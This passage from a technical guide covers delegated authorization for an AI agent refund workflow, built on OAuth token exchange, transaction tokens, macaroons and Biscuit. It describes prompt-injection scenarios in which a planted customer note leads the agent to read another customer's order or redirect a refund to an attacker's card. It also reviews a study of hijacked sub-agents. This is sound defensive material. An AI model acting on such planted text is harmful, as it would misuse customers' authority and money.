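The simplest solution is to forward the access token that the customer's browser received at login, which lets a program call services on the customer's behalf. Unlike the token now in the payload, it would be tied to one customer. But the task needs only one refund, and the token permits everything the customer may do at every service that accepts it, such as reading the order history or changing the delivery address. Every service that handles the token could do all of this, and so could an attacker who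 takes over any of them or copies the token from a queue.

Alternatively, the agent worker could call the order service through a *service account*, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The customer's token would then never leave the intake service. However, the agent worker would use the same account for every refund, so that account would need permission to read every order. If planted text led the agent worker to request another customer's order, the order service would return it. The agent worker would be a confused deputy, and the log would show only that it had read an order.

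### Exchanging one token for another

An internet standard from January 2020 offers a way to keep both the user and the service visible. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues describe how a service can trade the token it received for a new one meant for the next service. To look up the kettle order, the agent worker would do the following:

1. It authenticates to the authorization server, which issues the shop's tokens.
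2. It sends the customer's token as the `subject_token` and a token for its own identity as the `actor_token`. It also names the order service as the target and asks for permission to read orders.
3. The server validates both tokens, applies the shop's policy and issues a new token.

The new token could contain these claims:

```json
{
  "aud": "order-service",
  "exp": 1796464860,
  "scope": "orders.read",
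  "sub": "cust_4821",
  "act": {"sub": "agent-worker"}
}
```

`sub`, the subject, identifies the user whose authority the token carries, and `act`, the actor, identifies the service using that authority. The order service can now refuse a request for anyone else's order and record both parties in its log. Jones and colleagues call this arrangement *delegation*. If the agent worker sends only the customer's token, the result is *impersonation*, in which the new token names only the customer and the order service can't tell the agent worker from the customer.

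If the order service then needs to call a warehouse service, it can exchange its token for a new one. The new token names the order service as the actor and nests the agent worker inside that entry as an earlier actor. The warehouse service must base its decision only on the subject, the other top-level claims and the current actor. The token lists earlier actors only as a record. A customer's token can also contain a `may_act` claim, which names a party allowed to act for the customer.

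Exchanging a token doesn't cancel the original, so the agent worker still has it. Revoking the original doesn't automatically cancel the new one either. Jones and colleagues warn that if the server doesn't authenticate the service making the request, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

A service that receives a token may also misread what kind of entity its subject is. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that `sub` can hold a user, a service account or an AI agent, and that services rely on private conventions to tell them apart. The proposal would add the actor's type to the token, along with the authority that assigned the actor's name.

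These claims describe a general permission, which is their main limitation for the refund. A token that lets the agent worker request refunds for `cust_4821` covers all of that customer's orders, and the standard defines no claim for limiting the refund to $50 or to a particular card.

### A token for one transaction

Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, a draft standard whose current version is number 11, add those details. A transaction token is a short-lived signed token that carries the user, the purpose and fixed details of a request through every service in one trust domain. Only the *transaction token service* can issue it. For the kettle refund, the process starts at the intake service:

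1. The customer's browser sends the refund request with the customer's access token.
2. The intake service authenticates to the token service, for example with its workload identity. It sends the access token, the purpose of the request, and details such as the order number.
3. The token service validates the access token and checks whether the intake service may request this kind of transaction token. The purpose can't exceed what the access token permits.
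4. The token service decides which details to include. It may copy them from the request or determine them itself. Here it takes the ceiling from the shop's settings and the card from the order record.
5. The intake service passes the transaction token to the agent worker and keeps the access token to itself.
6. The agent worker verifies the signature, the trust domain and the expiry time. It then includes the unchanged token in its call to the order service, which makes the same checks.

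This is the content of the token, which the token service signs:

```json
{
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796465040,
  "aud": "shop.example",
  "txn": "97c1e0d2-5b1f-4f6e-9a53-0c8d2f7e4b19",
  "sub": "cust_4821",
  "scope": "refund.request",
  "req_wl": "intake-service.shop.example",
  "rctx": {"req_ip": "203.0.113.7"},
  "tctx": {
    "refund": "rf_3391",
    "order": "ord_5517",
    "max_amount": 50,
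    "payee": "card_7730"
  }
}
```

| Claim | Status | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iat` | Required | Time of issue, here 10:00 |
| `exp` | Required | Expiry, here four minutes later |
| `aud` | Required | The trust domain, outside which no service may accept the token |
| `txn` | Required | A unique number for this transaction |
| `sub` | Required | The user or system behind the transaction |
| `scope` | Required | The purpose, as narrow as the shop can define it |
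| `req_wl` | Required | The service that requested the token |
| `tctx` | Recommended | The *transaction context*, details that stay fixed throughout the chain |
| `rctx` | Recommended | The circumstances of the request, such as the customer's network address |

The agent worker can read `max_amount` but can't raise it, because it doesn't have the token service's private key. The transaction token must not contain the customer's access token, since a thief could extract the access token and use it long after the transaction token expired.

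A transaction token also doesn't authenticate the service that presents it, so Tulshibagwale and colleagues put it in a separate HTTP header, `Txn-Token`, and leave the usual header free for the caller's credentials. The payout worker still has to identify the sender, as described in the previous section.

### Which forged fields now fail

Suppose the payout worker takes every value it can from the token and ignores the copies in the payload:

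| Payload field | Result of a forgery |
|---|---|
| `user` | Fails, because the customer comes from `sub` |
| `role` | Fails, because the purpose in `scope` permits only a customer refund |
| `limit` | Fails, because the ceiling comes from the transaction context |
| `payee` | Fails, because the card comes from the transaction context |
| `amount` | Fails above $50, but $50 instead of $42 still passes |
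| `approved` | Succeeds, unless the worker also checks the review page's signature |
| `notes` | Succeeds, because the text is not in the token |
| `credential` | No longer needed |

The token service couldn't include the amount because the model hadn't proposed it yet. Once a staff member approves the refund, the review page can request a replacement token that also contains the approved $42. The replacement may add values or narrow the permissions, but it can't widen them or change the customer, the transaction number or the trust domain. The token service can also apply a different policy to each service, so the shop could allow only the review page to add an approved amount. This would prevent the agent worker from approving its own proposal.

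These protections depend on the payout worker's code. Tulshibagwale and colleagues specify how to validate a token but leave each service to decide what the token authorizes. A worker that verifies the token's signature but then reads `limit` from the payload is as exposed as before.

A bug can also attach a genuine token to the wrong request. Raut (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Tokens Best Current Practice*, considers such mix-ups the most severe risk in passing tokens between services, because the request succeeds without a visible error. If a worker handles ten refunds at once and keeps the current token in a shared variable, it may look up one customer's order with another customer's token. Raut requires separate storage for each request and recommends tests that try to cause mix-ups under heavy load. Caches need similar care. If the order service stores an answer without recording which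 customer it was for, the next customer may receive it.

### One issuer for the whole shop

Each trust domain has exactly one transaction token service, although it can run on several machines. An attacker who steals its signing key can issue a token for any customer, card and amount. The shop can limit this damage by keeping the review page's separate signature on each approval. The attacker would then need both keys to get a forged refund past the payout worker.

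The service also attracts attackers because requests to it contain access tokens. If an attacker changed the address in the intake service's configuration, customers' tokens would go to the attacker's server. The draft therefore requires the two services to authenticate each other.

If the token service is down, the shop must either stop refunds or pay them without a token. Raut generally advises against rejecting every request that lacks a valid token, and wants operators to have a switch that turns off token passing during an incident. Services that handle highly sensitive data may still require a token. The payout worker should also require one, just as it rejects unsigned messages.

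Introducing tokens gradually creates a similar gap. Raut describes three stages, in which services first only log invalid tokens, then require a token without verifying it, and finally verify it fully. In the second stage, any made-up string in the token's place could pass. The shop can use the first two stages to find broken connections, but shouldn't rely on the token to protect payments until the third.

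### An unsigned claim about the user

Some transactions start without an access token, such as a nightly job that refunds cancelled orders. For these cases, a service may describe the user in a token that it signs itself, or in an unsigned JSON object. The object needs only one field:

```json
{"sub": "cust_4821"}
```

The token service still authenticates the sender, and it must reject the request if it can't establish what the subject is allowed to do. But it relies solely on the sender's claim that the transaction concerns this customer. If the intake service may send such objects, an attacker who takes it over can obtain genuine transaction tokens for every customer of the shop. Requiring the intake service to present access tokens limits the attacker to customers whose tokens reach the service during the break-in.

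A self-signed token has nearly the same weakness, because its signature identifies the service making the claim but doesn't verify anything about the customer. An earlier version of the IETF draft *Txn-Tokens* (2025) required an expiry time in the unsigned object, but the current version does not. The shop should accept self-made claims only from named services and for named purposes. The nightly job could then request refunds for cancelled orders, while the intake service would always need a customer's access token.

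### Replay before the token expires

Tulshibagwale and colleagues write that a transaction token "is not resistant to replay attacks". Anyone who copies the refund token at 10:01 can present it for another three minutes, so services must not write complete tokens to their logs.

A service can record each transaction number until the token expires and reject a second request with the same number. The draft describes this as very strong protection, but several copies of a service would need to share the record. The check would also reject a legitimate second call, for instance if the agent worker looked up the order again before proposing an amount. It suits the payout worker better, since a refund needs only one payment. The payout worker still needs the table of paid refunds, because a customer who submits the same request twice receives two transaction numbers.

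The current version allows a replacement token to outlive the original, which the 2025 version did not. An attacker who controlled a service with permission to request replacements could therefore keep renewing a captured token before it expired. Tulshibagwale and colleagues recommend limiting the number of replacements where they can extend a token's life.

### Tokens that expire in the queue

Raut recommends token lifetimes under five minutes, based on how long requests normally take. The kettle refund waits an hour for a staff member, so the token from 10:00 expires long before the task continues. The token service isn't allowed to replace an expired token, so the worker that continues the task has to present something else.

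The current draft gives little guidance on what this should be. Its section on lifetimes explains that batch and offline tasks also use short-lived tokens, and refers to section 13.1, which covers only replay. The 2025 version described starting the job with a longer-lived access token, which the job then exchanges for short-lived transaction tokens as it needs them. For the refund, the access token would have to be kept in the checkpoint store. That brings back the problem of a stolen token, unless the shop restricts the access token to starting this kind of job.

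Letting the worker make its own claim about the user would be worse. The payout worker would read `cust_4821` from the queued payload, put it in an unsigned object and request a new token. If an attacker had forged the payload, the token service would issue a signed token containing the forged customer ID, and every later service would accept it.

A discussion in the IETF working group, *Batch or long running processes and extending lifetime of a token* (2024), considered a *batch token* that only the token service would accept. Raut has since developed this into a procedure, which the shop could use as follows:

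1. At 10:02, the agent worker has proposed $42, and its transaction token is still valid. It exchanges the token for a batch token that is valid for 24 hours and only for the use case `refund-review`.
2. The agent worker saves the batch token with the checkpoint.
3. At 11:02, a staff member approves the refund. The review page presents the batch token and proves its own identity.
4. The token service verifies the batch token and checks that the review page may continue `refund-review` tasks. It then issues a new short-lived transaction token with the original customer, ceiling and card.
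5. The review page has the approved amount added. Because the last queue may also be slow, it obtains another batch token for the use case `refund-payout` and sends it with the message.
6. When the payout worker collects the message, it exchanges this batch token for a new transaction token and checks the payment against it.

In Raut's example, a batch token may last up to seven days. Even the 24-hour token stays valid 360 times as long as the four-minute one, but a thief can't use the 24-hour token at the order service or the payout worker, and can't exchange it without the identity of an authorized service. Raut also recommends a fixed limit on the total life of a transaction, however often services pause and resume it.

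| Evidence presented after the wait | What it proves | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Expired transaction token | That the request was genuine an hour ago | Nothing, but the worker can't continue either |
| Customer's access token | That the customer gave this access to some program | Anything the token permits, until it expires |
| Worker's own claim | Only which worker is asking | Not applicable, but a forged payload becomes a signed token |
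| Batch token | That the token service accepted this transaction before the wait | Nothing without the identity of an authorized worker |

None of Raut's rules limits a batch token to one use. If an attacker puts a copy of the approved message back in the queue, the payout worker can exchange the batch token again, and only the table of paid refunds prevents a second $42 payout. A message can also arrive without its token, because the token travels as a message attribute and SQS allows at most ten per message. If a message already has ten, Raut has the sender log the problem and send the message without the token. The payout worker should set such a message aside instead of paying the refund.

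### A new token with old permissions

The transaction token issued at 11:02 has a new expiry time, but the facts in it date from 10:00. In Raut's procedure, the token service checks the batch token and the service presenting it before issuing the new token, but it doesn't check the customer. If the shop has closed the customer's account or lowered its ceiling to $30 since 10:00, the new token will still name the customer and permit $50.

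Similar gaps can arise without a queue. A transaction token may outlive the access token behind it, and checking whether someone has revoked that access token is optional. The shop should therefore have the token service look up the account and the current ceiling at every exchange. The token service may lower `max_amount` to $30, since that only narrows the permission. The payout worker still has to confirm the approval with the review service, as it does when it resumes from a checkpoint.

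Another early IETF draft would create the token later, which would avoid part of the wait. The service protecting a resource answers a request with a challenge. The client takes the challenge to an authorization server, which obtains any necessary approval and then issues a transaction token as evidence. In the shop, this token would be issued only after the staff member had agreed, so it wouldn't have to last through the review. It could also replace the `approved` field.

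### Recording which agents took part

A standard transaction token identifies the user and the service that requested it, but doesn't show whether an AI agent was involved. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes adding a claim, `agentic_ctx`, to show this.

Suppose the customer has an AI browser file the refund request. The shop doesn't control this agent and gives it a low assurance level, a rating of how far it trusts an agent. The shop's own agent worker has a high level. When the agent worker asks for a replacement token before calling the next service, the claim becomes:

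```json
{
  "agentic_ctx": {
    "originator": {"id": "ai-browser"},
    "proximate_agent": {"id": "agent-worker"},
    "chain_metadata": {
      "hop_count": 2,
      "min_assurance_level": "low"
    }
  }
}
```

The *originator* is the agent that started the transaction, and it never changes. The *proximate agent* is the latest agent to obtain a token. The *hop count* starts at 1 and rises by one each time another agent obtains a replacement token. The token service must reject a replacement once the count exceeds the operator's maximum, which stops agents from calling one another endlessly.

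The optional *minimum assurance level* is the lowest level of any agent in the chain, so it can fall but never rise. Without it, a request from the AI browser would look more trustworthy after passing through the shop's own agent, which Raut calls "identity laundering". The payout worker could require a second approval for any refund request whose level is low. Using the level this way goes further than the token exchange standard, which doesn't allow decisions based on earlier actors.

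The claim is accurate only if every agent obtains a replacement token. Raut recommends this in general and requires it where services base decisions on the hop count or assurance level. If the agent worker forwarded the original token instead, the payout worker would see a hop count of 1 and take the AI browser to be the latest agent. Raut therefore advises treating the count as a lower bound wherever replacement isn't mandatory.

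An outdated assurance level can be more dangerous. Suppose an agent with a high level passes a refund to a low-rated agent from an outside supplier, which forwards the token unchanged. The token still has the high level and a valid signature. The payout worker could detect this by comparing the proximate agent named in the token with the sender it has authenticated. An agent missing from the shop's register causes a similar error even if it requests a replacement token, because the token service treats it as an ordinary program and leaves the claim unchanged.

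The extension also conflicts with the main draft. In the main draft, services pass the token on unchanged, and replacing it is an exception that may defeat its purpose. With the extension, every agent has to contact the token service before its next call. The token shows only the first and latest agents, so investigators need the token service's log to identify the agents in between.

Raut requires the code that requests tokens to be separate from the model. The model must not be able to call that code as a tool, and no token may appear in the text the model reads or writes. Otherwise, a planted note could lead the model to reveal a token or request one for the wrong purpose. A receiving service can't tell from the token whether the sender followed these rules.

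### Calling a service in another trust domain

Suppose the customer has to return the kettle, and the shop orders a label from a courier company. The courier can't accept the shop's transaction token, which is valid only in the shop's trust domain and contains internal details. Fletcher, Kasselman and O'Dell (2026), in *Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile for OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining*, propose an exchange at the boundary:

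1. The shop's service presents the transaction token to the shop's own authorization server.
2. That server removes what the courier doesn't need, replaces the customer's identifier with one the courier recognizes, and issues a signed grant.
3. The shop's service presents the grant to the courier's authorization server and receives an access token for the label service.

The companies must first agree on which identifiers and details the grant may contain. The courier can then issue its own transaction token for its internal services. A separate IETF draft, *Cross-domain Transaction Tokens* (2026), is also meant to carry a transaction's context across domains.

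### Drafts and known deployments

Token exchange is a published standard, but everything described here that builds on it is still a draft. As of late November 2026, the latest version of Tulshibagwale and colleagues' *Transaction Tokens* was from July 30. According to its status page, the working group had reached consensus and planned to submit the text in December to the IESG, which approves internet standards. The batch token, the agents extension and the cross-domain profile are individual proposals at an earlier stage.

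These formats are still changing. In July 2025 the purpose claim was named `purp`, and it is now `scope`. In April 2026, an earlier version of Raut's agents extension used two fields, `actor` and `principal`, instead of the current claim. A team that adopts these formats now should keep the code that reads them in one shared library, so that it only has to update that code in one place.

There is little public evidence of deployment. Raut, who works at Amazon, bases the recommendations on production systems in which hundreds of internal services pass on such tokens, but names no company and gives no figures on failures, delays or prevented attacks. Raut also doesn't describe these as agent systems, so the tokens remain publicly untested in systems where a model chooses the next call.

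## Delegation that can only narrow

Only the transaction token service can narrow a transaction token, so a service has to request a replacement to pass on less authority. The holder of a *capability token* can narrow it without contacting anyone. For example, a service with a token for refunds of up to $50 could limit it to $42 before passing it on. Security engineers call this *attenuation*. Attenuation is safe only if the next holder can narrow the token further but can't restore authority that an earlier holder removed.

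### A chain of tags

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, built such a token from message authentication codes. A *macaroon* contains an identifier, a list of restrictions (the paper calls them *caveats*) and a single tag. The service that will eventually act on the token creates it with a secret *root key*, K. It computes the first tag from K and the identifier. Each new restriction then produces a new tag, with the previous tag as the key:

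```text
T0 = MAC(K, identifier)
Ti = MAC(Ti-1, restriction i)
```

The token carries only the latest tag. Someone who holds T3 can add a fourth restriction, because computing T4 takes only T3 and the new text. To remove the third restriction, they would have to present T2, the key used to compute T3. A secure MAC doesn't reveal its key, so they can't recover T2 from T3. Editing an earlier restriction fails for the same reason.

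Every restriction has to hold. If the original token permits a set of actions P, and each restriction permits a set Cᵢ, the restricted token permits P ∩ C₁ ∩ ... ∩ Cₙ. Adding another restriction can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged. If a token already carries `amount <= 50`, a holder who adds `amount <= 5000` gains nothing, because the earlier limit still applies.

### The refund in two hops

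Suppose the payout worker has given the intake service a macaroon for refunds of up to $50. For the kettle, two services narrow it:

```text
Payout worker    T0 = MAC(K,  "m_88")
                 T1 = MAC(T0, "amount <= 50")
Intake service   T2 = MAC(T1, "customer == cust_4821")
                 T3 = MAC(T2, "payee == card_7730")
Review page      T4 = MAC(T3, "amount <= 42")
                 T5 = MAC(T4, "time < 11:12")
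```

At 10:00 the intake service limits the token to one customer and one card and passes it, with the tag T3, to the agent worker, which saves it in the checkpoint. When a staff member approves the refund at 11:02, the review page adds the amount and a ten-minute deadline, and puts the token in the last queue with the tag T5.

The payout worker starts from K, recomputes all six tags and compares the last one with T5. It then checks each restriction against the pending payment and looks up the customer in the shop's order records instead of trusting the payload. An attacker who changes the card in the queue invalidates the tag. If the review page had mistakenly written `amount <= 40`, the $42 payment would fail, and no later service could raise the limit.

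Narrowing a token does not restrict broader copies of it. The checkpoint store still contains the version with T3, which permits $50 and has no deadline. A macaroon is a bearer credential, so anyone who copies that version can use it. `amount <= 42` limits each payment, not the total, so the payout worker still needs its table of paid refunds.

### Making approval a condition

The agent worker could skip the review altogether by sending the version with T3 straight to the payout worker, because none of its restrictions mentions approval. Birgisson and colleagues' *third-party caveats* close this gap by requiring proof from another service. The intake service could add one before passing on the token:

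1. It chooses a random key and encrypts one copy, together with the condition "staff approved `rf_3391`", so that only the review page can read it.
2. It encrypts a second copy of the key with the macaroon's current tag. The payout worker can recompute that tag, but the agent worker receives only a later one.
3. It adds both encrypted copies to the macaroon as a restriction.
4. When a staff member approves the refund, the review page uses the random key to create a second macaroon, called a *discharge*. It can add its own restrictions there, such as $42 and ten minutes.
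5. The review page ties the discharge to the main macaroon by hashing their tags together, so that another service can't reuse it with a different token.
6. The payout worker decrypts the random key and verifies both macaroons.

The agent worker can't remove the condition or create the discharge. However, the review page has to authenticate the staff member before issuing the discharge, because the cryptography doesn't show whether a person made the decision.

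### Biscuit and verification without a secret

As with any MAC, whoever can verify a macaroon can also forge one. This is acceptable while only the payout worker verifies the token, but if the order service also had to verify it, that service could create refund permissions.

Biscuit, an open token format, uses public-key signatures instead. According to its documentation, a token is a chain of signed blocks that any program with the issuer's public key can verify. The issuer signs the first block with its private key. That block's signature also covers a new public key, and the matching private key lets the holder sign one more block, which introduces another new key. Under the specification, the holder destroys each of these private keys after use, so a recipient who removes the last block doesn't have the key needed to extend the token from the block before it. A holder can also *seal*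 a token so that nobody can add to it.

Restrictions in Biscuit are also easier to check consistently. A macaroon restriction is a string of bytes, so each developer has to invent a format and write the code to evaluate it. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) gives this as the reason for choosing a variant of Datalog, a small logic language. The ceiling for the kettle could be written as `check if amount($a), $a <= 42`.

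The added features also add risks. Biscuit lets an outside service contribute a signed block, much as the review page contributes a discharge. Miggo's *CVE-2024-41949* describes how a malicious holder could forge the request for such a block and trick the outside service into trusting the wrong key. If the review page's block required a second approval signed with the finance team's key, an attacker might be able to substitute their own key.

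Macaroons have no agreed standard either. In slides on using macaroons with OAuth, Madden (2024) lists this as a reason to avoid them. Speed is rarely the deciding factor. In Birgisson and colleagues' Python prototype, adding a restriction took 55 microseconds and verifying a token took 96. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, measured 110 to 447 microseconds to verify Biscuit tokens with zero to five delegations, also in Python.

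### Delegation tokens designed for agents

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) builds on Biscuit. Each delegation block lists the permitted tools, a spending ceiling, and a written reason for the delegation. In one of Prakash's examples, a coordinating agent may use every tool and spend up to $5.00. It gives a research agent the search and browsing tools with a $0.50 limit, and the research agent gives a temporary agent only the search tool with a $0.10 limit. The temporary agent can add a final block reporting its result and a cost of $0.03, but by default nobody verifies that report.

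Each ceiling applies to a single token. An agent with $0.50 can give ten sub-agents $0.50 each without violating any rule, and the verifier checks only that the stated budget isn't negative. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the software that runs the agents.

Prakash's tests ran only six scripted attacks, 100 times each. AIP rejected every attempt, while ordinary signed tokens rejected 67%. Ordinary tokens have no rules against the two attacks they missed, which were delegating too many times and leaving the reason blank.

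Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, keeps each delegation as a separate signed token. The holder of the parent token signs the child, and the child contains a hash of its parent. The service that receives the chain compares each token with the one before it:

- The child may not add tools or expire later than its parent.
- Each argument must have limits at least as strict. If the parent allows an `amount` of up to 50, the child may set it to exactly 42, but not to a range up to 60.
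- The chain may not exceed the depth that the first issuer set.
- The caller must sign each request, including its arguments, with the private key that belongs to the last token.

The last rule is needed because these chains include every broader parent token in full. Macaroons avoid this weakness by dropping the old tag whenever someone adds a restriction. When Neil Madden asked on the IETF's OAuth mailing list what stops a recipient from using a parent, Niyikiza (2026) replied that the recipient would need the parent holder's private key. The protection therefore fails if two services share a key. The design deliberately keeps the parent valid because a coordinating agent may need to create several narrower tokens and still act itself.

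Two other drafts use similar chains. In Li, Wang and colleagues' *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (2026), an authorization server ties the first token to a client's key, and the client can use that key to sign a narrower token for another client. IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026) applies the idea to standard OAuth access tokens and adds published lists of revoked tokens.

| Proposal | How a holder narrows the token | What stops use of a broader parent |
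|---|---|---|
| Macaroon | Computes a new tag from the old one | The recipient never gets the old tag |
| AIP | Adds a signed Biscuit block | The recipient lacks the temporary key needed to cut off a block |
| Niyikiza's draft | Signs a separate child token | The recipient lacks the parent holder's private key |

None of the agent proposals is an established standard. Niyikiza's draft is an individual submission at version 01, and formal verification of its narrowing rules was still in progress when it appeared in June.

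### Narrowing by the holder or by an issuer

A central issuer can narrow tokens too, as with the token exchange and transaction tokens described earlier. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) associates central exchange with systems under one administration, and narrowing by holders with decentralized networks of agents. The choice affects more than speed:

| | The holder narrows | A central issuer narrows |
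|---|---|---|
| Cost of each hop | Local computation, but the token grows, by 340 to 380 bytes per delegation in AIP | A request to the issuer, and hand-offs stop if the issuer is down |
| Revocation | The issuer may not know which narrower tokens exist | The issuer knows every token and can refuse the next exchange, but services must still learn about tokens already in use |
| Audit | The chain arrives with the request, but unused tokens leave no central record | One log can cover every exchange, including refused ones |
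| Checking that authority only narrows | Built into the tag or signature chain, or checked by each receiving service | The issuer's job |

A chain also doesn't always show who took part in it. Anyone who held a macaroon could have added a given restriction to it, and Biscuit's temporary keys don't identify their users. In Niyikiza's draft, each signature identifies a key, and the operator has to record which service that key belongs to. Prakash has each agent sign its block with its own key, which would give an investigator more information about who took part.

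A central issuer suits the shop better. Its refunds pass through a handful of services in one trust domain and wait an hour for approval, so a request to the issuer at each step adds almost no delay. Narrowing by the holder makes more sense if an agent creates dozens of short-lived sub-agents, or if the next service belongs to another company that can't contact the shop's issuer.

### Delegation to a hijacked agent

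How much narrowing helps depends on what happens once an attacker controls an agent. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, published on August 31, assume the worst case, in which the attacker chooses everything the model outputs. They ask whether the agent can still exceed the authority someone delegated to it, under four threats:

- *Confused deputy.* Planted content leads an agent to use its legitimate authority for the attacker.
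- *Token theft and replay.* The attacker copies a token and uses it from elsewhere.
- *Privilege escalation.* Planted content leads an agent to acquire or use permissions that its task doesn't need.
- *Compromised sub-agent.* The attacker takes over an agent or tool to which another agent gave too much authority.

From these they derive eight requirements:

| Requirement | Main threats |
|---|---|
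| R1. Every hop's authority traces back to a person's grant | Confused deputy, compromised sub-agent |
| R2. Each delegation can only narrow authority | All except token theft |
| R3. A token works only for the workload that received it | Token theft |
| R4. Credentials are short-lived | Token theft, escalation |
| R5. Keys and secrets rotate automatically | Token theft |
| R6. Revocation reaches enforcement points promptly | Confused deputy, compromised sub-agent |
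| R7. A tamper-evident log links each privileged action to its delegation chain | All, by detection |
| R8. Code outside the model makes every authorization decision | All |

Dantuluri and Sundi first built a default runtime to represent common practice. It gave the main agent one broad bearer token, passed that token unchanged to sub-agents and tools, and let the model decide whether an action was allowed. All four attacks succeeded, as expected, because they had designed the runtime without any of the eight protections.

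The assessment of real frameworks is more informative, although its methods varied:

| Framework | Method | Threats that the defaults prevent | Requirements that the defaults meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran a workflow with a scripted agent | None | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None | None |
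| MCP, July 2026 version | Read the authorization specification | Token theft, partly | R4 fully; R1, R3, R5, R6 and R8 partly |

Only the LangGraph result comes from running an attack. The scripted agent stood in for a hijacked model, which is reasonable for testing whether anything outside the model would block a forbidden call. "None" means that developers have to add protection themselves, and the three frameworks are not presented as authorization systems. According to Dantuluri and Sundi, Mellafe Zuvic reached the same conclusion about LangChain and LangGraph in a separate audit.

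MCP does better because each access token names the server it is for, so a thief can't use it at another server. But MCP has no rule for narrowing authority when one agent delegates to another. The framework comparison rates its support for key rotation and revocation as partial, but a second comparison, of standards, lists both as out of scope. Actual servers may offer less protection than the specification describes. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% exposed tools without any authentication.

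### What the authorization broker achieved

Dantuluri and Sundi then wrote an *authorization broker*, a program of about 160 lines of Python that sits between agents and tools. It works in five steps:

1. Each agent proves its workload identity.
2. The authorization broker issues a token based on the user's login and the authority the user granted.
3. When an agent delegates a subtask, the authorization broker issues a narrower, short-lived token that only the receiving agent's workload can use.
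4. Every tool call goes through the authorization broker, which verifies the token and its restrictions and logs the delegation chain.
5. If someone revokes a token, every token derived from it stops working.

The restrictions accumulate as in a macaroon, but agents can't narrow tokens themselves because narrowing requires the authorization broker's secret. The results therefore support narrowing by a central issuer but provide little evidence about narrowing by holders.

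The authorization broker blocked all four threats and 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a restriction or using the child of a revoked token. It accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. In 2,000 randomized scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 combinations of tool and resource with an ordinary bearer token, but an average of only 1.5 with the broker. On a laptop, each decision took about 2.6 microseconds and each token exchange about 5.4.

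The 200,000 rejections mainly rule out careless errors in the code, because a random guess has practically no chance of matching a sound MAC. The 1.5 is the average size of the subtasks in the synthetic scenarios, and a real subtask could need far more. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the ratio depends on these choices, but stress that a sub-agent's reach stays the same as the company adds tools. That follows from the design and would hold elsewhere, provided someone delegates only what the subtask needs. The times are too short to include a network request to a separate machine.

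The authorization broker stopped the scripted confused deputy's action because it fell outside the grant. The broker would still allow a $42 refund for an undamaged kettle, because that refund falls within the grant.

In a further test, a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity. Dantuluri and Sundi state this as an assumption of their design. An attacker who runs code inside the payout worker, as with the deserialization flaws described earlier, has both the token and the identity. The token is then no safer than a bearer token, although its restrictions still apply.

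The authors work for VotalAI and have not released the implementation, so nobody outside the company can check it. VotalAI sells a related product called LLM Shield, which the measurements don't cover. The authors also haven't connected the authorization broker to any of the four frameworks or tested it with a live model. The work is good evidence that a small program can enforce narrow grants with little overhead, but weak evidence about how often real agents would receive grants that fit their tasks.

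### Who decides how narrow a subtask is

The cryptography prevents authority from widening, but someone still has to choose the restrictions. If the model chooses them, planted text can influence the choice. Suppose the first token allowed refunds to any card, and the agent worker was supposed to fill in the payee. A customer's note could lead it to add `payee == card_9999`, the attacker's card. Every check would pass, because limiting refunds to one card narrows the token. Niyikiza warns that a compromised agent in the middle of a chain can narrow a token to suit an attacker in this way, and recommends limiting the number of hops partly for this reason.

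In the refund workflow, the intake service's code can avoid the problem by copying the customer and card from the order before the model reads anything. The model then chooses only an amount within the ceiling, and a staff member confirms it. For an open-ended request, ordinary code can't determine in advance which restrictions fit. Surapani and colleagues discuss PAuth, a system that derives a task's limits from the user's words, but they note that requests can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may include more than the user intended.

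Surapani and colleagues suggest that the risk of an operation should determine who authorizes it. For low-risk reads, the agent may carry a narrow token. For medium-risk operations, the service that owns the resource should check both the agent and the user. For payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, a person should approve again.

Restrictions can also be too tight. An agent whose token doesn't cover a legitimate step has to stop or ask for more permissions, and developers may respond by issuing broad tokens to every agent. Niyikiza similarly says that if an issuer sets the limit on delegation depth too low, agents are more likely to share a broad token than to create a narrow one. The shop should therefore count refused legitimate refunds as well as blocked attacks.

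### Revocation while a message waits

Suppose the fraud team closes the customer's account at 11:05, three minutes after the approval. The payout worker is running behind and doesn't collect the message until 11:07. The macaroon's tag is valid and its deadline is still five minutes away, so a worker that checks only the token sends the $42.

A shorter deadline would reduce this risk, but more refunds would expire in the queue. Prakash recommends lifetimes under an hour instead of a revocation system, and Niyikiza suggests that the last token in a chain should last only as long as one tool call. Neither fits a queue with unpredictable delays. No holder can extend an expired token, because that would widen it. The review page could derive a new token from the broader copy kept in the checkpoint, but a thief might also find that copy there.

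With a longer-lived token, the payout worker has to check whether it has been revoked. Birgisson and colleagues describe storing root keys in a database under each macaroon's identifier. Deleting the key for `m_88` invalidates that macaroon and everything derived from it. But the intake service uses `m_88` for every customer, so this would stop every customer's refunds. To stop only one customer's refunds, the payout worker can refuse tokens that contain `customer == cust_4821`, or look up the account.

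A list of revoked tokens can be more precise. In a standard published by the RFC Editor, services use lists of token hashes to identify tokens that are no longer valid. But an issuer can't list a token it has never seen. If a holder created the narrower token offline, the issuer has to list a parent, and the payout worker must check every token in the chain. Niyikiza leaves revocation out of the draft and describes the loss of control over individual tokens as inherent in offline verification. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes revocation that spreads through a delegation chain in real time, but a worker that keeps an old copy of the list for five minutes would still pay at 11:07.

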